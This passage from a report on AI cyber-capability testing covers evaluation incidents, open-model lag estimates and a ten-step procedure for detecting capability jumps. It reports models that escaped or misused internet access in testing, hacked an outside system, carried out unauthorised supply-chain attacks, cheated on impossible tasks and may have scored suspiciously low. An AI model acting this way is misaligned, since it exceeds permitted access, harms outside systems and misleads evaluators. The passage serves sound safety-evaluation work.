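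AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It has since begun adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens and finer controls on internet access. Staff had noticed the problem only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

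*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes another testing accident, in which a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The AISI incident does not directly contradict this, because AISI had switched off some of the filters on Mythos 5, but it shows how much can depend on those filters during testing.

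Safer tests can make a jump harder to measure. A real attacker can search the internet and download tools, so a model tested in a sealed environment may score lower than it would in practice. If testers seal the environment after testing one generation, they also have to rerun that model under the new restrictions to compare it fairly with the next one.

Impossible tasks help to reveal cheating but need particular care. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more serious rule-breaking, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed for the intended solution.

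### What happens after release

A developer can restrict or withdraw its own model, but it cannot stop others from catching up. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The strongest open model in the study, GLM-5.2, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

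If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model should have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for the jumps of that spring. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend. If open models kept to the old trend, those seven months would be added to the usual lag, and open models would catch up between March and June 2027. Defenders should probably not count on the later dates, because open models may have sped up too. Attacks with open models are also cheap. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made much less progress.

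Evidence from real attacks comes later and is harder to link to a particular model. When the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, Martin noted that one of the automated hacking tools involved was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission. The NCSC finds that these tools are noisy and easy to detect, which would not count against them in tests on a cyber range without defenders.

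Testing after release can also change the assessment of a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's pre-release test, Astra never went after the decoys. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By then, OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

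### A procedure for detecting a jump

The following procedure is a synthesis that no developer or institute has published as a whole. Each step addresses a problem that testers encountered in 2025 or 2026.

1. Before testing, write down the trend from earlier models and the score it predicts for the new one. Fix the number of attempts, the token budgets and the result that would count as a jump. State separately which abilities would require new safeguards.
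2. Choose tests that the previous model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and add some that it never passes but that give partial credit. Include vulnerabilities disclosed after the new model's training data ends. Keep an easier test for ruling abilities out only while ordinary models still fail it.
3. Secure the test environment on the assumption that the model will try to leave it. Allow internet access only where the test needs it, watch the runs live and make sure someone can stop them. Run deliberately impossible tasks only in a fully sealed environment.
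4. Run quick tests on checkpoints throughout training, and always before staff start using the model. Repeat the full set on the version intended for release, and record which checkpoint produced each score.
5. Test the old and new models under matched conditions, at several levels of effort. Report how the gap changes with the budget.
6. Read a sample of transcripts from successes and failures. Count refusals, remove successes that came from cheating, and treat a suspiciously low score as a reason for further training or prompting.
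7. Compare the result with the written prediction, allowing for chance. If the new model is well above trend, repeat the comparison on a second, independent test.
8. If the tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, restrict the model first and investigate afterwards. Have experts test it on real, hardened software without helping it, and give the previous model the same targets.
9. Let outside testers examine the release version, and decide who gets access on the basis of what the model can do without its safeguards.
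10. After release, retest the model when better harnesses appear, and compare the predictions with open models' progress and with real attacks. Replace each test before the next generation saturates it.
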